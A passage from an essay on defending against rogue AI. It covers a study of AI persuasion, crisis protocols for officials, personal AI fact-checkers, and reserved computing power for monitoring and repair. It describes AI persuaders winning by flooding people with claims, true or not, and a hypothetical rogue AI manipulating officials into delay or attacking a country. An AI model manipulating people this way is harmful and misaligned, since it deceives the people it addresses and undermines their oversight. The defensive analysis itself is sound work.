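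The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and participants had almost no ability to tell when a partner was making things up.

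These results do not show that an AI could talk a minister out of an emergency order. The participants were paid volunteers discussing British policy questions with strangers, usually for about 14 minutes, and had little to lose by changing their minds. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an attacker who wants a day's delay does not need a lasting change of opinion. Knowledge of the subject seems to offer only modest protection, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones.

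The results suggest that officials in a crisis could take a simple precaution by getting advice in short written messages, at a fixed pace and from named people, and refusing long exchanges with any AI. That would remove the AI's advantage in volume, though it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater. Emergency plans could also name inexpensive measures that start automatically unless somebody stops them, so that an attacker would have to persuade someone to intervene rather than just to wait.

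Buterin proposes that each person have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and checks what others tell them. He cites a Taiwanese app that scans messages for suspicious links and rumors. He thinks that in a fast crisis it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. Kokotajlo replies that in his scenario nobody would have a trustworthy checker almost as capable as the persuader, and that American leaders would rightly refuse one built by the Chinese rival. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether such an assistant helps. Since the number of claims matters so much, even a modest program that flagged unsupported ones might be useful, and people could build it before any superintelligence existed.

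### Who pays for capacity that sits idle

Barak wants a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power always devoted to safety research, monitoring and repair. He chose a constant share because he doesn't expect a pause to catch up on safety between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and its wide use. At $2.50 per chip-hour, reserving a tenth of a 100,000-chip cluster for defense would cost about $219 million a year, several times the total budget of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve.

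Between emergencies, the chips could search for software flaws or monitor other AI systems, as long as operators could interrupt that work within minutes. Barak expects that safety may sometimes require more computing power for monitoring an AI than for running it, which would leave little for a crisis.

Jackson gives companies and countries a selfish reason to pay. He expects damaging AI incidents to become normal and argues that the winners will be those who keep the most benefit after paying for the damage. A firm that adopts AI later but recovers from accidents faster could overtake an earlier adopter. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems with little spare time or capacity to deal with errors. A reserve is this kind of spare capacity, and a business trying to cut costs will be tempted to get rid of it.

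Jackson's argument works best for ordinary incidents, where the company that pays for protection also avoids the loss. He has in mind incidents that cost millions to billions of dollars, well short of a global catastrophe. A company that helped to stop a rogue AI from attacking a whole country would receive only a tiny part of the benefit, so it would spend too little. Towns solved a similar problem by paying for fire brigades with taxes. Governments could pay cloud companies for priority use of chips in an emergency, or require large data centers to set some aside.

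Money spent during the emergency would buy much less. Barak points out that better tools for finding flaws would be of little use without the existing systems for sending authenticated updates to computers, and replacing old technology is slow. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method of computing a digital fingerprint for a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems were still using MD5 in 2020.
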